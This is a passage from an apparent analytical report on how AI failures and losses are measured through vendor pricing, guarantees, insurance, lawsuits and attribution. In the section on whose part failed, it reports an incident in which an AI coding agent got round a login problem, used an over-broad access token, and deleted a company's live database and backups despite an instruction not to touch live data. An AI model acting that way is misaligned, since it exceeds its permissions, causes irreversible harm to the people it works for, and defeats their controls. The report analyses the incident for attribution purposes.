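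All five cases involve published documents, which strangers could read and check. False citations are also unusually easy to catch, since anyone can search for the cited work. Outsiders cannot check a flawed market forecast in a confidential report, and a simple search would not expose the error. The client may not want to publicise the problem, particularly if it has already acted on the advice. These cases are good evidence that trained professionals can miss AI errors in expensive work, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many reports consultants write with AI.

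Disputes with software vendors are even harder to find. One user of Fin, a customer-service agent sold by Intercom, complained that it wrongly treated conversations as resolved. The user added that Intercom had already fixed the billing problem. Outsiders know about this only because the user, bosbeest, posted the complaint on a public forum under the title *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*.

### Paying only when the AI succeeds

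Under outcome pricing, the customer pays only when the AI achieves a defined result, so every unbilled attempt could in principle count as a recorded failure. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports a 2026 survey in which 23% of companies that build AI products used outcome pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. OpenAI has also begun offering it to some large customers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

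Customer service AI vendors that charge by result usually charge per "resolution". Intercom charges $0.99 for each one, under rules set out in Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. A resolution is confirmed if the customer says the answer helped. It is assumed if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, even if they were frustrated. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge.

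Other vendors define a resolution differently. Zendesk counts one if the customer does not make contact again within 72 hours, while Salesforce's Help Agent requires the customer to say that the case was resolved, according to CX Foundation (2026). The same chatbot would have a much higher resolution rate under Zendesk's rule than under Salesforce's, because many satisfied customers never reply. The analyst Craig Durr points out in TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem* that the company that chooses the definition also sends the bill.

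This kind of record is least reliable when a chatbot gives a convincing wrong answer. Jake Moffatt believed what Air Canada's chatbot told him and bought his tickets, so a vendor with Intercom's rules could have charged for the conversation as a success. A vendor also usually earns no fee when its chatbot passes a difficult question to a person, even though the chatbot has not failed.

An invented example shows how the unbilled share can fall while the failure rate rises. A chatbot handles 10,000 conversations, and the vendor bills 6,500 of them as resolutions. The chatbot gives wrong answers in 650 of the billed conversations and 700 of the others, so its failure rate is 13.5%. The vendor then changes it to hand fewer conversations over to staff. Out of the same 10,000 conversations, it now answers 1,500 that it would previously have handed over without giving a wrong answer, and it gets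 500 of them wrong. None of these customers complains, so the vendor bills all 1,500 as resolutions. The unbilled share falls from 35% to 20%, while the failure rate rises to 18.5%.

### Guarantees without a published payout rate

Some vendors offer refunds to customers who are unhappy with their AI. According to *What is the Fin Guarantee?*, Intercom offers new customers a refund of up to $1 million within 90 days, once they have used its AI, Fin, in at least 250 paid conversations. Customers don't have to give a reason, so even a complete list of refunds would include some requested because plans changed rather than because the AI failed.

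Intercom also promises customers with more than 250,000 conversations a month that they can join a programme that pays them $1 million if Fin resolves less than 65%. A customer just above the minimum size would pay about $161,000 a month at the list price and a 65% resolution rate, so the payment is worth roughly six months' fees. The promise is substantial, but whether Intercom has to pay depends on its own definition of a resolution.

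Smaller vendors offer less money and exclude some conversations. Richpanel's *50% Resolution Guarantee* refunds 30 days of fees if its agents resolve fewer than half of "eligible" conversations. Fini sets its target at 90% but leaves out fraud reviews, legal escalations and other cases that need a lot of human work. Its higher target therefore doesn't show that its product is more reliable than Richpanel's.

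An insurer can also back a performance guarantee. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and its *aiSure* page describes cover for both AI vendors and companies that use AI. The Bermuda-based insurer Mosaic offers up to €15 million of such cover with Munich Re. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives examples of possible targets, such as detecting at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. The insurer compares the model's predictions with what happened and pays for losses if the model misses its target.

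These policies come closer than any other financial record to measuring failures, because the parties count both correct and incorrect results. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting said the product already has "claims experience" behind it, but neither company gives figures. No vendor or insurer appears to have published a refund or payout rate for AI performance.

A published payout rate would show how often models fell short of their guarantees, not how often they made mistakes. Suppose a fraud tool is guaranteed to detect 98% of fraud and detects 98.5% on average. A customer with 1,000 fraudulent transactions a year should expect 15 misses, and the guarantee allows 20. By chance alone, the tool would exceed 20 misses and trigger a payout in about 8% of years. For a customer with 10,000 fraudulent transactions a year, it would almost never trigger a payout, even though its failure rate is the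 same.

Payouts also depend on how the policy defines a mistake. In an example from Munich Re, a bank insures its property valuation model, and the insurer pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. Payouts under such a policy would leave out every error that human valuers also make. To interpret a payout rate, outsiders would need the target, the number of predictions and the rule for counting errors. With all three, they could check whether models do worse in real use than in the tests the insurer relied on when it agreed to cover them.

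### Contract terms that leave losses with the customer

Most buyers of AI have much weaker protection. Vendors' standard terms typically cap their liability at 12 months of fees and offer no performance warranty, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), which summarises a report by Gallagher Re and the AI insurer Testudo. Liability caps were normal in software contracts long before generative AI, so they don't show that vendors expect their AI to fail.

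Suppose a firm pays $120,000 a year for a chatbot that gives many people the same wrong answer, and the error costs the firm $2 million. Under the usual cap of one year's fees, the firm can recover at most 6% of its loss from the vendor. If a legal dispute would cost $100,000, the firm has little reason to start one. It also has less reason to investigate whether the fault lay in the model, the vendor's software or its own instructions, so the cause may never be recorded.

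Without a performance warranty, the firm may have no claim even for the $120,000, because a wrong answer doesn't break any promise in the contract. Deloitte's client had a stronger position because it could argue that the last payment depended on the quality of the report.

Vendors may also offer an indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's costs if someone else sues. Hill and Pocock describe these indemnities as limited, and the ones large AI developers advertise mostly cover copyright and other intellectual property claims. A company sued over an AI-generated image may be able to pass the claim to the vendor, while a company whose chatbot misleads a customer usually has to pay for the mistake itself. A vendor's list of claims could therefore make copyright seem to cause more trouble than wrong answers.

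When a vendor pays, it often wants the customer to keep the settlement confidential. This stops other customers with the same problem from learning that they could ask for money too. The customer may readily agree, especially if it would rather not tell its own clients what happened.

These terms can make a vendor's product look more reliable without preventing any errors. CSIS argues that the remaining losses fall on the companies that deploy AI and, through them, on consumers.

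### When vendors gain by measuring failures

Outcome pricing gives vendors a reason to find and fix errors, because they bear the cost of failed attempts. When Intercom introduced its $0.99 price, it expected each resolution to cost it $1.21, according to Rike and Buchanan. Intercom says in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that it now carries much of the risk of poor performance. If each attempt costs a vendor $0.50 whether or not it succeeds, a vendor charging $0.99 per resolution loses money at a 50% resolution rate and earns about 14 cents per conversation at 65%. If the vendor charged for every conversation instead, its resolution rate would not directly affect its earnings.

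This incentive reduces actual failures only if the vendor's measure of success is accurate. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* concedes that a vendor has a conflict of interest when its own AI decides which conversations were resolved and its billing depends on the result. The article recommends a separate quality score, but its example is Fin's own AI-based score, so the conflict remains.

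Intercom lets companies open every conversation they were charged for, so they can check the answers themselves. If a company's staff reviewed 400 randomly chosen billed conversations and found wrong answers in 10%, the true share would probably be within about three percentage points of that. The staff would need to look up the correct answers rather than judge whether the person asking seemed happy. Few vendors could object to this, and the company could repeat the review each time the vendor updated the model.

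Guarantees encourage similar checks before a sale. Mosaic and Munich Re need past predictions and real outcomes to judge whether a promised accuracy level is realistic, so a vendor that has never measured its errors will struggle to get cover. Public buyers can demand records too. Since the Deloitte case, the Department of Finance has issued contract templates that require consultants to get approval for the AI systems they use, check the output and keep detailed records. If agencies also counted the errors found in those checks, they could calculate how often AI-assisted work goes wrong instead of relying on outsiders to notice mistakes.

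## What do court records show?

Lawsuits are easier to find than refunds, because courts usually publish complaints and decisions, while companies settle with customers in private. Several organisations count lawsuits involving AI, and their totals are rising fast. But most of the suits whose subject is known concern how developers trained their models, so the totals are poor evidence of how often deployed systems fail. Individual case files are more useful, since they can show how an error happened and what it cost.

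### How many lawsuits are there?

The most widely quoted count comes from Testudo, a start-up that sells insurance against AI lawsuits. Hill and Pocock published it in March 2026 in *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a report for the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. According to Risk & Insurance's summary of the data, plaintiffs filed more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025. Filings grew by 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025.

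If those percentages refer to new suits each year, about half of the 700 were filed in 2025. The report also puts growth from 2021 to 2025 at 978%, which implies roughly 30 suits in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. CSIS treats the 978% as growth in the running total, which would mean about 65 suits by the end of 2021. Either number seems high for a technology that few businesses used then, so Testudo probably defines a generative AI lawsuit broadly.

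Other compilers define AI litigation differently. Law students and a professor compile GW Ethical Tech Initiative's *DAIL*, the Database of AI Litigation at George Washington University. They add cases from the complaint onwards, as soon as they hear of them, and ask readers to report any they have missed. They leave out patent disputes, the largest category that Risk & Insurance reports from Testudo's data, at 11.9%. Armilla's *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* (2025) describes an insurer's own database, which includes regulators' enforcement actions. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Tort case tracker* counts only product liability and defamation suits against AI companies.

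| Source of the count | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Testudo, reported by Risk & Insurance | US suits related to generative AI, 2020–2025 | Over 700 |
| Wolfe Research, reported by CSIS | Consumer suits related to AI against US businesses, 2025 alone | About 800 |
| DAIL, as used by RAND and reported by Hinton | Generative AI suits | 249 |
| Armilla | US suits and enforcement actions over AI since 2012 | 189 |
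| Chat GPT Is Eating the World | US product liability and defamation suits against AI companies, to November 2025 | 19 |

Wolfe Research found more suits in one year than Testudo found in six. Armilla recorded only 14 new filings in 2025 up to mid-October, whereas Testudo's figures imply a few hundred for the year. Yet Armilla also describes "a sustained surge" in litigation. Even Gallagher Re has used a very different number. Its later report mentions more than 200 active cases involving AI and machine learning, according to the Captive.com article *Gallagher Re*, though this count presumably leaves out cases that have ended.

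The compilers' counts are closer for narrow categories. Copyright suits make up 11.2% of Testudo's total, or about 78 suits, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Latest U.S. Map of All Copyright Suits v. AI cos* (2026) lists 85 by late February 2026. The totals therefore seem to differ mainly because the compilers define AI lawsuits differently.

Testudo had a product to sell when it chose its definition. It published the 137% figure in January 2026, when it was about to launch its insurance (Macgregor, 2026, *Testudo to launch Lloyd's capacity-backed GenAI liability offering*). Its chief executive told Ross (2026) that its software scans US litigation data to find sources of litigation risk, and that it can quote a price within an hour.

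Other compilers also have something to sell. Armilla offers AI insurance, and the consulting firm J.S. Held reported when it launched a litigation dashboard that AI filings had grown by 56.5% a year for five years, according to Consulting Magazine's *J.S. Held Launches AI Litigation Tracking Tool* (2026). That growth compounds to a ninefold increase. These firms can produce an alarming figure from real cases alone if they define AI cases broadly and start from a low count.

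### What the suits are about

RAND's study of AI insurance examined 249 lawsuits, and Hinton reports that 150 of them (60%) concerned alleged violations of intellectual property or improper training by developers. A developer that trained a model on pirated books could lose such a case even if the model answered every question correctly. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors is by far the largest sum in this litigation, but it is not evidence of how often the company's models make mistakes.

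Some of the other 99 suits also aren't about failures, since they involve someone misusing a model. Armilla found that only 5% of its cases, or about ten, related to "hallucinations or misrepresentations", which suggests that far fewer than 99 suits are about failures.

Shareholder suits also raise the totals. DLA Piper's *AI-related securities class action filings are on the rise* (2025) counts class actions over companies' statements about AI: seven in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in 2025 up to mid-September. Such a suit doesn't necessarily mean that an AI system failed, because an executive can exaggerate what a system does even if it works well.

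The law firm Jones Walker sees copyright disputes shifting from training data to the outputs of deployed systems, as in Disney's suit against the image generator Midjourney. But such a lawsuit need not involve a failure from the user's point of view, because a user who asks for a picture of a famous cartoon character and gets one may be satisfied.

RAND also looked at public incidents and found a different pattern. Of 713 generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, 599 (84%) related to misinformation and deepfakes. Many of these are frauds in which the software did what the criminal wanted. Scams using synthetic media were again the largest category in the database's roundup for February to April 2026 (AI Incident Database, 2026).

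Incidents outside the remaining 114 could also be failures. An analyst could reasonably file a chatbot's false claim that someone is a murderer under misinformation, but it is also plainly a failure of the system. Published totals do not separate such errors from deliberate deception.

Companies that merely use AI are nearly absent from both counts. Their cases "barely register in the data yet" (Sellers, 2026, *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*). Judges do find AI-fabricated citations in lawyers' filings, but the parties are usually suing over something else.

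### Cases about wrong answers

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) warns that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for answers their chatbots invented. The usual example is still *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline was ordered to pay C$812.02 after its chatbot gave wrong advice on bereavement fares.

Jake Moffatt claimed C$880 from Air Canada at the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Moffatt had to prove that each of five things was "more likely than not": that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

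None of the five points required evidence of how often the chatbot was wrong, so the tribunal had no reason to ask how many other passengers the chatbot had misled.

The other prominent cases concern AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above search results. In Germany, people who searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond with the word "scam" got a summary that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. A Munich court found that the system had confused the publishers with companies suspected of fraud, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*.

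On 12 June 2026 the court ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims. It rejected the defence that a disclaimer told users to check the answers, ASIS International reports, and Google said it would appeal. PC Gamer reports that Google also had to pay 80% of the legal costs. The order is a preliminary injunction rather than a final judgment, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*, so it doesn't put a value on the harm. Google both built and deployed the system, so this is a case against a deployer as well as a developer.

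In a US case over a much larger sum, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River sued Google over summaries that accused it of misleading customers, among other things. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the summaries. The company says it lost $25 million in sales in 2024, and it is seeking more than $110 million.

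CSIS includes the $110 million in a list meant to show how widely losses vary when AI "confidently" produces false content. The list also contains the C$812 from Air Canada, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake fraud, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. But criminals made the deepfake on purpose, the settlement was about copyright, and a plaintiff has only asked for the $110 million. Only the Air Canada figure is a sum that a tribunal awarded for a wrong answer. The list therefore isn't good evidence of how widely AI losses vary, though they may well vary as much as CSIS suggests.

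In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss another defamation suit against Google, brought by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In September a different judge let part of the author James Keene's defamation suit against the company go ahead. Such rulings usually mean only that the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would support a legal claim.

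Some important cases against businesses that use AI for decisions are also unresolved. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the plaintiffs are challenging a health insurer's use of AI to help decide which care to cover. Armilla cites the case to show that healthcare companies can be directly liable for such decisions. A patient may lose far more from a wrongly refused treatment than Moffatt lost on two flights, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that the refusals were wrong and that the AI caused them.

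### Which failures reach a court

A person who has lost money to an AI error will usually sue only if the likely award exceeds the cost of suing. Someone with a 70% chance of winning $800 can expect $560 on average, and a lawyer's fee could easily exceed that. Lerners LLP's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* explains that Moffatt could pursue such a small sum because the tribunal handles claims of up to C$5,000. Moffatt had no lawyer, the tribunal decided the case without an oral hearing, and the fees were C$125. The tribunal also published its reasons, which many small-claims courts don't do.

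Customers with small losses can sometimes combine them in a class action, but many consumer contracts forbid this and require disputes to go to a private arbitrator. If a chatbot's error costs 100,000 customers $20 each, they lose $2 million in total but might never file a lawsuit. By contrast, people whom an AI system defames often have no contract with the company that covers the false statement, which may be one reason defamation is so prominent among the public cases about wrong answers.

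Injured people and their lawyers are also more willing to sue "deep-pocket" targets, according to earlier RAND research cited in *LawAI Research Notes I*. In AI disputes, this can shift claims from small deployers to large developers and vendors. *Mobley v. Workday* shows how a claim can move up the supply chain. CSIS describes Workday as a deployer, but Armilla explains that Workday sells software for screening job applicants, and that the plaintiff sued it rather than the employers that used the software. The court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. Counting only the named defendants would make it look as if the employers had no problem.

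Lawyers may also turn down cases with large losses because liability may be hard to prove. Many legal scholars think victims will ordinarily be unable to prove negligence or a product defect because AI decisions are so opaque, according to an abstract by Mark Geistfeld that LexBlog reproduces. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that victims would not have to prove negligence under strict product liability, but that courts have typically treated software as a service and may not apply that rule to language models.

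Many suits settle before a judge decides whether the system failed. Google has settled suits over the chatbot app Character.AI, for example. The complaint remains public after a settlement, so a researcher can count the allegation but often can't tell whether it was true.

The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to the number of harmful events. The law firm Edelson (2026) filed seven suits against AI companies for families affected by one school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In the tort tracker, product liability suits rose from six to 13 because plaintiffs filed seven against OpenAI on one day in November 2025. Conversely, thousands of job applicants could join the single case against Workday.

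New legal arguments can increase filings even if AI makes no more mistakes than before. Lawyers in Florida have used a 1969 law on the security of communications to sue companies over tracking tools and chatbots on their websites, according to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. The plaintiffs in these cases claim that the website collected data wrongfully, so the accuracy of the chatbot's answers is irrelevant. RAND uses the term "legal shock" for the wider problem, in which a ruling or enforcement action suddenly makes a common practice grounds for suing many companies at once.

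Lawsuits over AI failures can become more common even as the failures become rarer. Suppose there are 200,000 failures in a year and one in 10,000 leads to a lawsuit, for a total of 20 suits. The next year, a court ruling triples the share of failures that people sue over, while better models halve the number of failures. Courts then receive 30 suits, an increase of 50%. Government policy could also raise the share of failures that lead to lawsuits. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

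### Why tried cases are unusual

The few disputes that reach a verdict are not a random sample of all disputes. George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave the classic explanation in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). They argued that the two sides normally settle when they roughly agree about who would win, because settling saves them both the cost of a trial. Trials happen mainly when the outcome is hard to predict and the two sides disagree about it.

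Suppose a customer claims $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $15,000 more than a settlement. The company thinks the customer has a 40% chance of winning, so it would pay up to $55,000 to settle: the $40,000 it expects to lose plus the $15,000 it would save. If the customer estimates the chance at 60%, she will accept anything above $45,000, and they can agree on a figure in between. If she estimates it at 80%, she wants at least $65,000 and they go to trial. In general, they go to trial if:

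(customer's estimate − company's estimate) × award > extra cost of a trial for both sides

When the evidence is clear, the two sides should make similar estimates of the outcome and settle. The cases that go to trial are therefore mostly close ones, and Priest and Klein showed that, under certain assumptions, plaintiffs will win about half of them, regardless of what share of all disputes they deserve to win.

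The next table applies this idea to two invented chatbots. Each leads to 1,000 disputes, and customers win half of the unclear cases that go to trial. The newer chatbot makes fewer errors, so the company is clearly at fault in fewer of its disputes.

| Type of dispute | Share tried | Older chatbot: disputes | Trials | Customer wins | Newer chatbot: disputes | Trials | Customer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
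| Company clearly at fault | 2% | 700 | 14 | 14 | 300 | 6 | 6 |
| Unclear | 40% | 100 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Company clearly not at fault | 2% | 200 | 4 | 0 | 600 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 58 | 34 (59%) | 1,000 | 58 | 26 (45%) |

If we count half of the unclear disputes as the company's fault, the share of disputes in which it was at fault falls from 75% to 35%. But customers' win rate at trial falls only from 59% to 45%, and the number of trials doesn't change. An analyst who looked only at verdicts would miss most of the improvement.

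The prediction of a 50% success rate assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake, which is doubtful in AI cases. A customer may care only about her own refund, while the company worries that thousands of other customers will rely on a ruling in her favor. The company would then settle the claims it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win, so customers would win fewer than half of the trials. Air Canada may also have been concerned about more than the single claim, since paying Moffatt's C$880 would probably have been cheaper than having an employee defend the case.

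Priest and Klein also assumed that both sides estimate the outcome about equally well. But in an AI dispute, the company may have complete logs while the customer has only a screenshot. Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that when one side has private information, plaintiffs could win almost any share of trials. Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argued in 2014 that changes in success rates can still provide some information about changes in the underlying disputes. In the invented example, the success rate moved in the right direction, which fits their view.

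There are still too few verdicts on AI errors to use any of these methods. Even a perfect correction would describe disputes rather than failures. The Royal Gazette reports that Freddie Scarratt of Gallagher Re has asked whether insurers should estimate frequency and severity from lawsuits or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Testing looks like the better choice, at least for estimating frequency.

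### What a case file can establish

Court records are much better at showing how a particular failure happened. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes an amended complaint, filed in October 2026, that gives the dates and wording of the statements Keene objects to. Keene says that in May 2025 Google's AI described him as serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that contained no such statement. He alleges that an AI Overview repeated the life sentence on 15 June 2026 and that false claims continued into late September, long after he had told Google about the problem.

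If Keene's allegations are true, the error lasted more than a year and continued after a direct complaint. A company survey or an insurer's cause code would almost never contain that kind of detail. But Keene has not yet proved his allegations, and a court complaint gives only one side's account.

The Wolf River complaint describes a customer who cancelled, competitors who mentioned the false claims to potential clients, and Reddit users who repeated them. Researchers can use this kind of evidence to trace the harm from a wrong answer through to a lost sale. The Munich ruling explains the error itself, which came from mixing up different companies. Developers could test for that mistake by asking a system about businesses with similar names or in the same trade.

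The best evidence usually comes later in a case, from sworn testimony and from *discovery*, in which each side can make the other hand over relevant documents. Armilla reports that the plaintiffs in the Workday and UnitedHealth cases are winning the right to find out how the companies made, checked and supervised their AI decisions. Such records can also help a defendant. In 2021 New York's financial regulator investigated claims of discrimination over the Apple Card and found no violations by the card's underwriter, Goldman Sachs. Armilla attributes this result partly to good documentation.

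Discovery could supply the total number of uses, which is needed to calculate a failure rate and which other loss records lack. If a court made a company hand over 50,000 chatbot conversations, and an expert found 20 wrong answers in a random sample of 500, the system's failure rate would be about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5% to 6%. That rate probably wouldn't be typical of other systems, because people are more likely to sue over systems that perform badly. Courts also often let companies keep such material confidential, so the public might never see the result.

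An AI system may have changed by the time a court case produces evidence about it. Armilla notes that courts often judge harms from models that companies deployed years earlier. Moffatt's case was quick by comparison, but it produced no technical evidence, because the tribunal could hold Air Canada responsible without finding out what had produced the chatbot's answer.

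## How is a loss attributed to AI?

*Attribution* means judging whether an AI system caused a loss and, if so, whose part of the system caused it. When insurers or researchers label something an "AI loss", they may mean that someone used AI in the work, that the AI caused the loss, or that a particular company's part of the system was at fault. Most records have room for only one label, so readers can't tell which of these the labeler meant.

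Suppose an accountant uses an AI tool to prepare a tax return, the return leaves out some income, and the client has to pay a penalty. AI was involved, but it caused the loss only if the tool dropped the income, and the client may never have mentioned that income to the accountant. Even if the tool did drop it, the fault could lie in the model, the software built around it, the accountant's settings, or the accountant's decision to file the return unchecked.

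AI's involvement in a loss is usually the easiest thing to establish, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the loss. If a firm's staff use AI for 60% of their work and it has no effect on their errors, about 60% of the firm's losses will still involve AI. That share will rise as software companies build AI into ordinary office programs, even if the AI never causes a loss.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, propose a stricter test, in which the AI's output or action must be a substantial cause of the loss, not merely incidental to it. The loss can have other causes too, so it still counts if an AI error made a human error worse. But two claims handlers could reasonably disagree about whether a minor AI error was a substantial cause if a competent accountant should have caught it.

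### Whose part failed?

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental companies. The software company Cursor made the agent, which reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder's account, which Leung and colleagues summarise, the agent ran into a login problem in a test environment and searched the company's code for a way around it. It found an access token created for managing web domains and used it to send a single delete command to Railway, which hosted the data.

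| Part of the system | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Model | It reportedly ignored an explicit instruction not to touch live data |
| Vendor's product | The agent could send a destructive command without a person's approval |
| Deployer's set-up | The agent could read a token with much broader permissions than its task needed |
| Hosting company's design | Railway stored the backups with the data, so one command deleted both |
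| User's reliance | Someone trusted a written instruction to keep the agent away from live data |

This was one failure, because the agent took an action it should not have taken, but the size of the loss depended heavily on the token and the backups. If the same model made the same mistake at a company with separate backups, that company could lose just an hour's work.

Courts don't always need to establish AI's role in a loss. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026), which summarises a report by the broker WTW, explains that when AI causes injury or property damage, courts focus less on whether AI was involved than on whether someone took reasonable care. When the harm is financial, developers, data providers, system integrators and users may dispute who was responsible. A settlement can divide the cost among them without anyone establishing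 which part failed.

Trout and colleagues describe how an investigator could tell whether a fault lies in the model or in the vendor's or deployer's work. She could run the same prompts on the model without the surrounding software. She could also check whether the company had trained the model further on inaccurate data, whether the system had retrieved the wrong documents, and whether its standing instructions had put inappropriate pressure on the model.

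One rerun isn't enough, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If the bare model makes the mistake 5% of the time, 20 reruns have a 36% chance of all being correct. The investigator would need 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. She would also need access to the same version of the model.

### Would a person have made the same mistake?

A company that replaces staff with AI will want to know whether the AI causes more losses than the staff did. If an AI system makes 30 costly errors in 1,000 tasks and employees would have made 20, the switch has added ten losses, but all 30 errors count toward the AI's failure rate.

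The company can't tell from these totals how many of the 30 losses its employees would have avoided. If all 20 of their errors had been on tasks the AI also got wrong, they would have avoided only ten of the AI's losses. If none had been, they would have avoided all 30 but caused 20 different ones. To find out, the company would need people and the AI to do the same tasks independently.

The comparison is even harder for a single claim. An insurer could give the tax records to another accountant, who includes the missing income. But that accountant knows something went wrong with the return and will probably be more careful than usual. It would be fairer to hide the disputed return in a batch of ordinary ones and have several accountants work through them, but few claims could justify the cost.

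### Four losses that CSIS groups together

CSIS attributes the four losses on its list to "the same underlying failure mode", confident false content, and uses them to argue that insurers can't predict the cost of a typical AI claim. The losses look much less alike when we ask whose AI was involved and what caused each one.

| Event | Whose AI? | What caused the loss? | Failure of a deployed system? |
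|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot, C$812 | Air Canada's | A false statement about refunds that a customer believed | Yes |
| Fraud on the engineering firm Arup, about $25 million | The criminals' | People who used fake video and voices to deceive an employee | No |
| Wolf River's defamation claim against Google, over $110 million | Google's | Allegedly, false AI summaries that drove customers away | Yes, if the allegations are true |
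| Anthropic's copyright settlement, $1.5 billion | Anthropic's | The company's use of pirated books | No |

In the Arup case, everyone on the video call except the targeted employee was fake. Hong Kong police said the scammers had used YouTube video and audio of the real people (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The employee put aside his initial suspicions and made 15 transfers (Fortune, 2024). Arup said "none of our internal systems were compromised" (Dezeen, *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*). Leung and colleagues exclude this kind of fraud from their framework because only the attackers used AI. They would include it if the fake video had deceived the company's own AI system, such as a customer service agent.

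Wolf River's case is about a deployed system's output, but the amount of the loss is uncertain. The company put its damages for 2024 at about $25 million, then less than three months later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The case returned to a Minnesota state court in January 2026.

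Wolf River's best evidence of causation is the customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025, but that cancellation isn't part of the loss for 2024. To support the larger figures, the company would have to show that other customers left because of the summaries, not because of its prices or a weak market for solar panels. It would also have to subtract the money it saved by not doing the lost work.

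Anthropic's settlement is the clearest mismatch with CSIS's description. The judge found that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of books from pirate websites, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026). The authors who sued did not allege that the chatbot Claude had given users infringing text, as U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC* notes. Publishers Weekly reports that the judge wrote that they challenged "only the inputs, not the outputs". A court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, though Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) says several appeals have followed.

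The four amounts total about $1.6 billion. The copyright settlement makes up 92% of that and Wolf River's unproved claim about 7%. The one confirmed failure, Air Canada's, accounts for less than a millionth. The total is therefore useless as a measure of what wrong answers cost. CSIS still has a point about pricing, because an insurer that covered every kind of AI liability in one policy might have to pay for several of these events.

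### Lawsuits about what companies say about AI

The same problem affects shareholders' "AI washing" suits, where the alleged cause of the loss is a statement about AI.

Suppose a company tells investors that its chatbot handles 80% of customer calls without help, when it actually handles 40% correctly and passes the rest to staff, as designed. If the share price falls when investors find out, they may have a good case against the company, even though the chatbot never gave a wrong answer. If the chatbot had instead misled thousands of customers while executives praised its accuracy, the record should include both the failures and the false statement, as separate entries. The fall in the share price would still be a poor measure of the customers' losses from the wrong answers.

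These suits can greatly affect published totals. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026) counts 15 AI-related class actions by investors in six months, compared with 16 in all of 2025. They made up 13% of the main category of filings but nearly three-quarters of alleged investor losses, according to InvestmentNews' *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026). Cornerstone's category also covers more than AI washing. CFO Dive reports that the largest group of suits concerned AI development, followed by data centres and then AI hardware or infrastructure, and a suit over a company's data centre plans is not evidence of how often chatbots make mistakes.

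### The evidence an investigator needs

Leung and colleagues distinguish reconstructing an event from reconstructing the state of the AI system when it happened. A customer's screenshot can prove what a chatbot wrote. To find out why the chatbot wrote it, an investigator needs to know which instructions, documents, model version and permissions the system had at that moment.

| Evidence | What it can help establish |
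|---|---|
| Instructions, user messages and retrieved documents | Whether the system had bad information or misused good information |
| Model name, version and settings | Whether the error followed a change to the model |
| Actions taken, accounts used and permissions | What the AI did, and whether it should have been able to do it |
| Human approvals and overrides | Whether anyone checked the work |
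| Final output, its effect on the business and the loss calculation | Whether the AI's behaviour led to the loss, and how much of it |

The CER framework gives each AI loss three scores from 0 to 3. The *control boundary* score measures whether technical limits kept the AI within its permitted role. *Evidence reconstruction* measures whether surviving records can show what the system did and how that led to the loss. *Insurance response* measures whether the firm has insurance that would cover such a loss.

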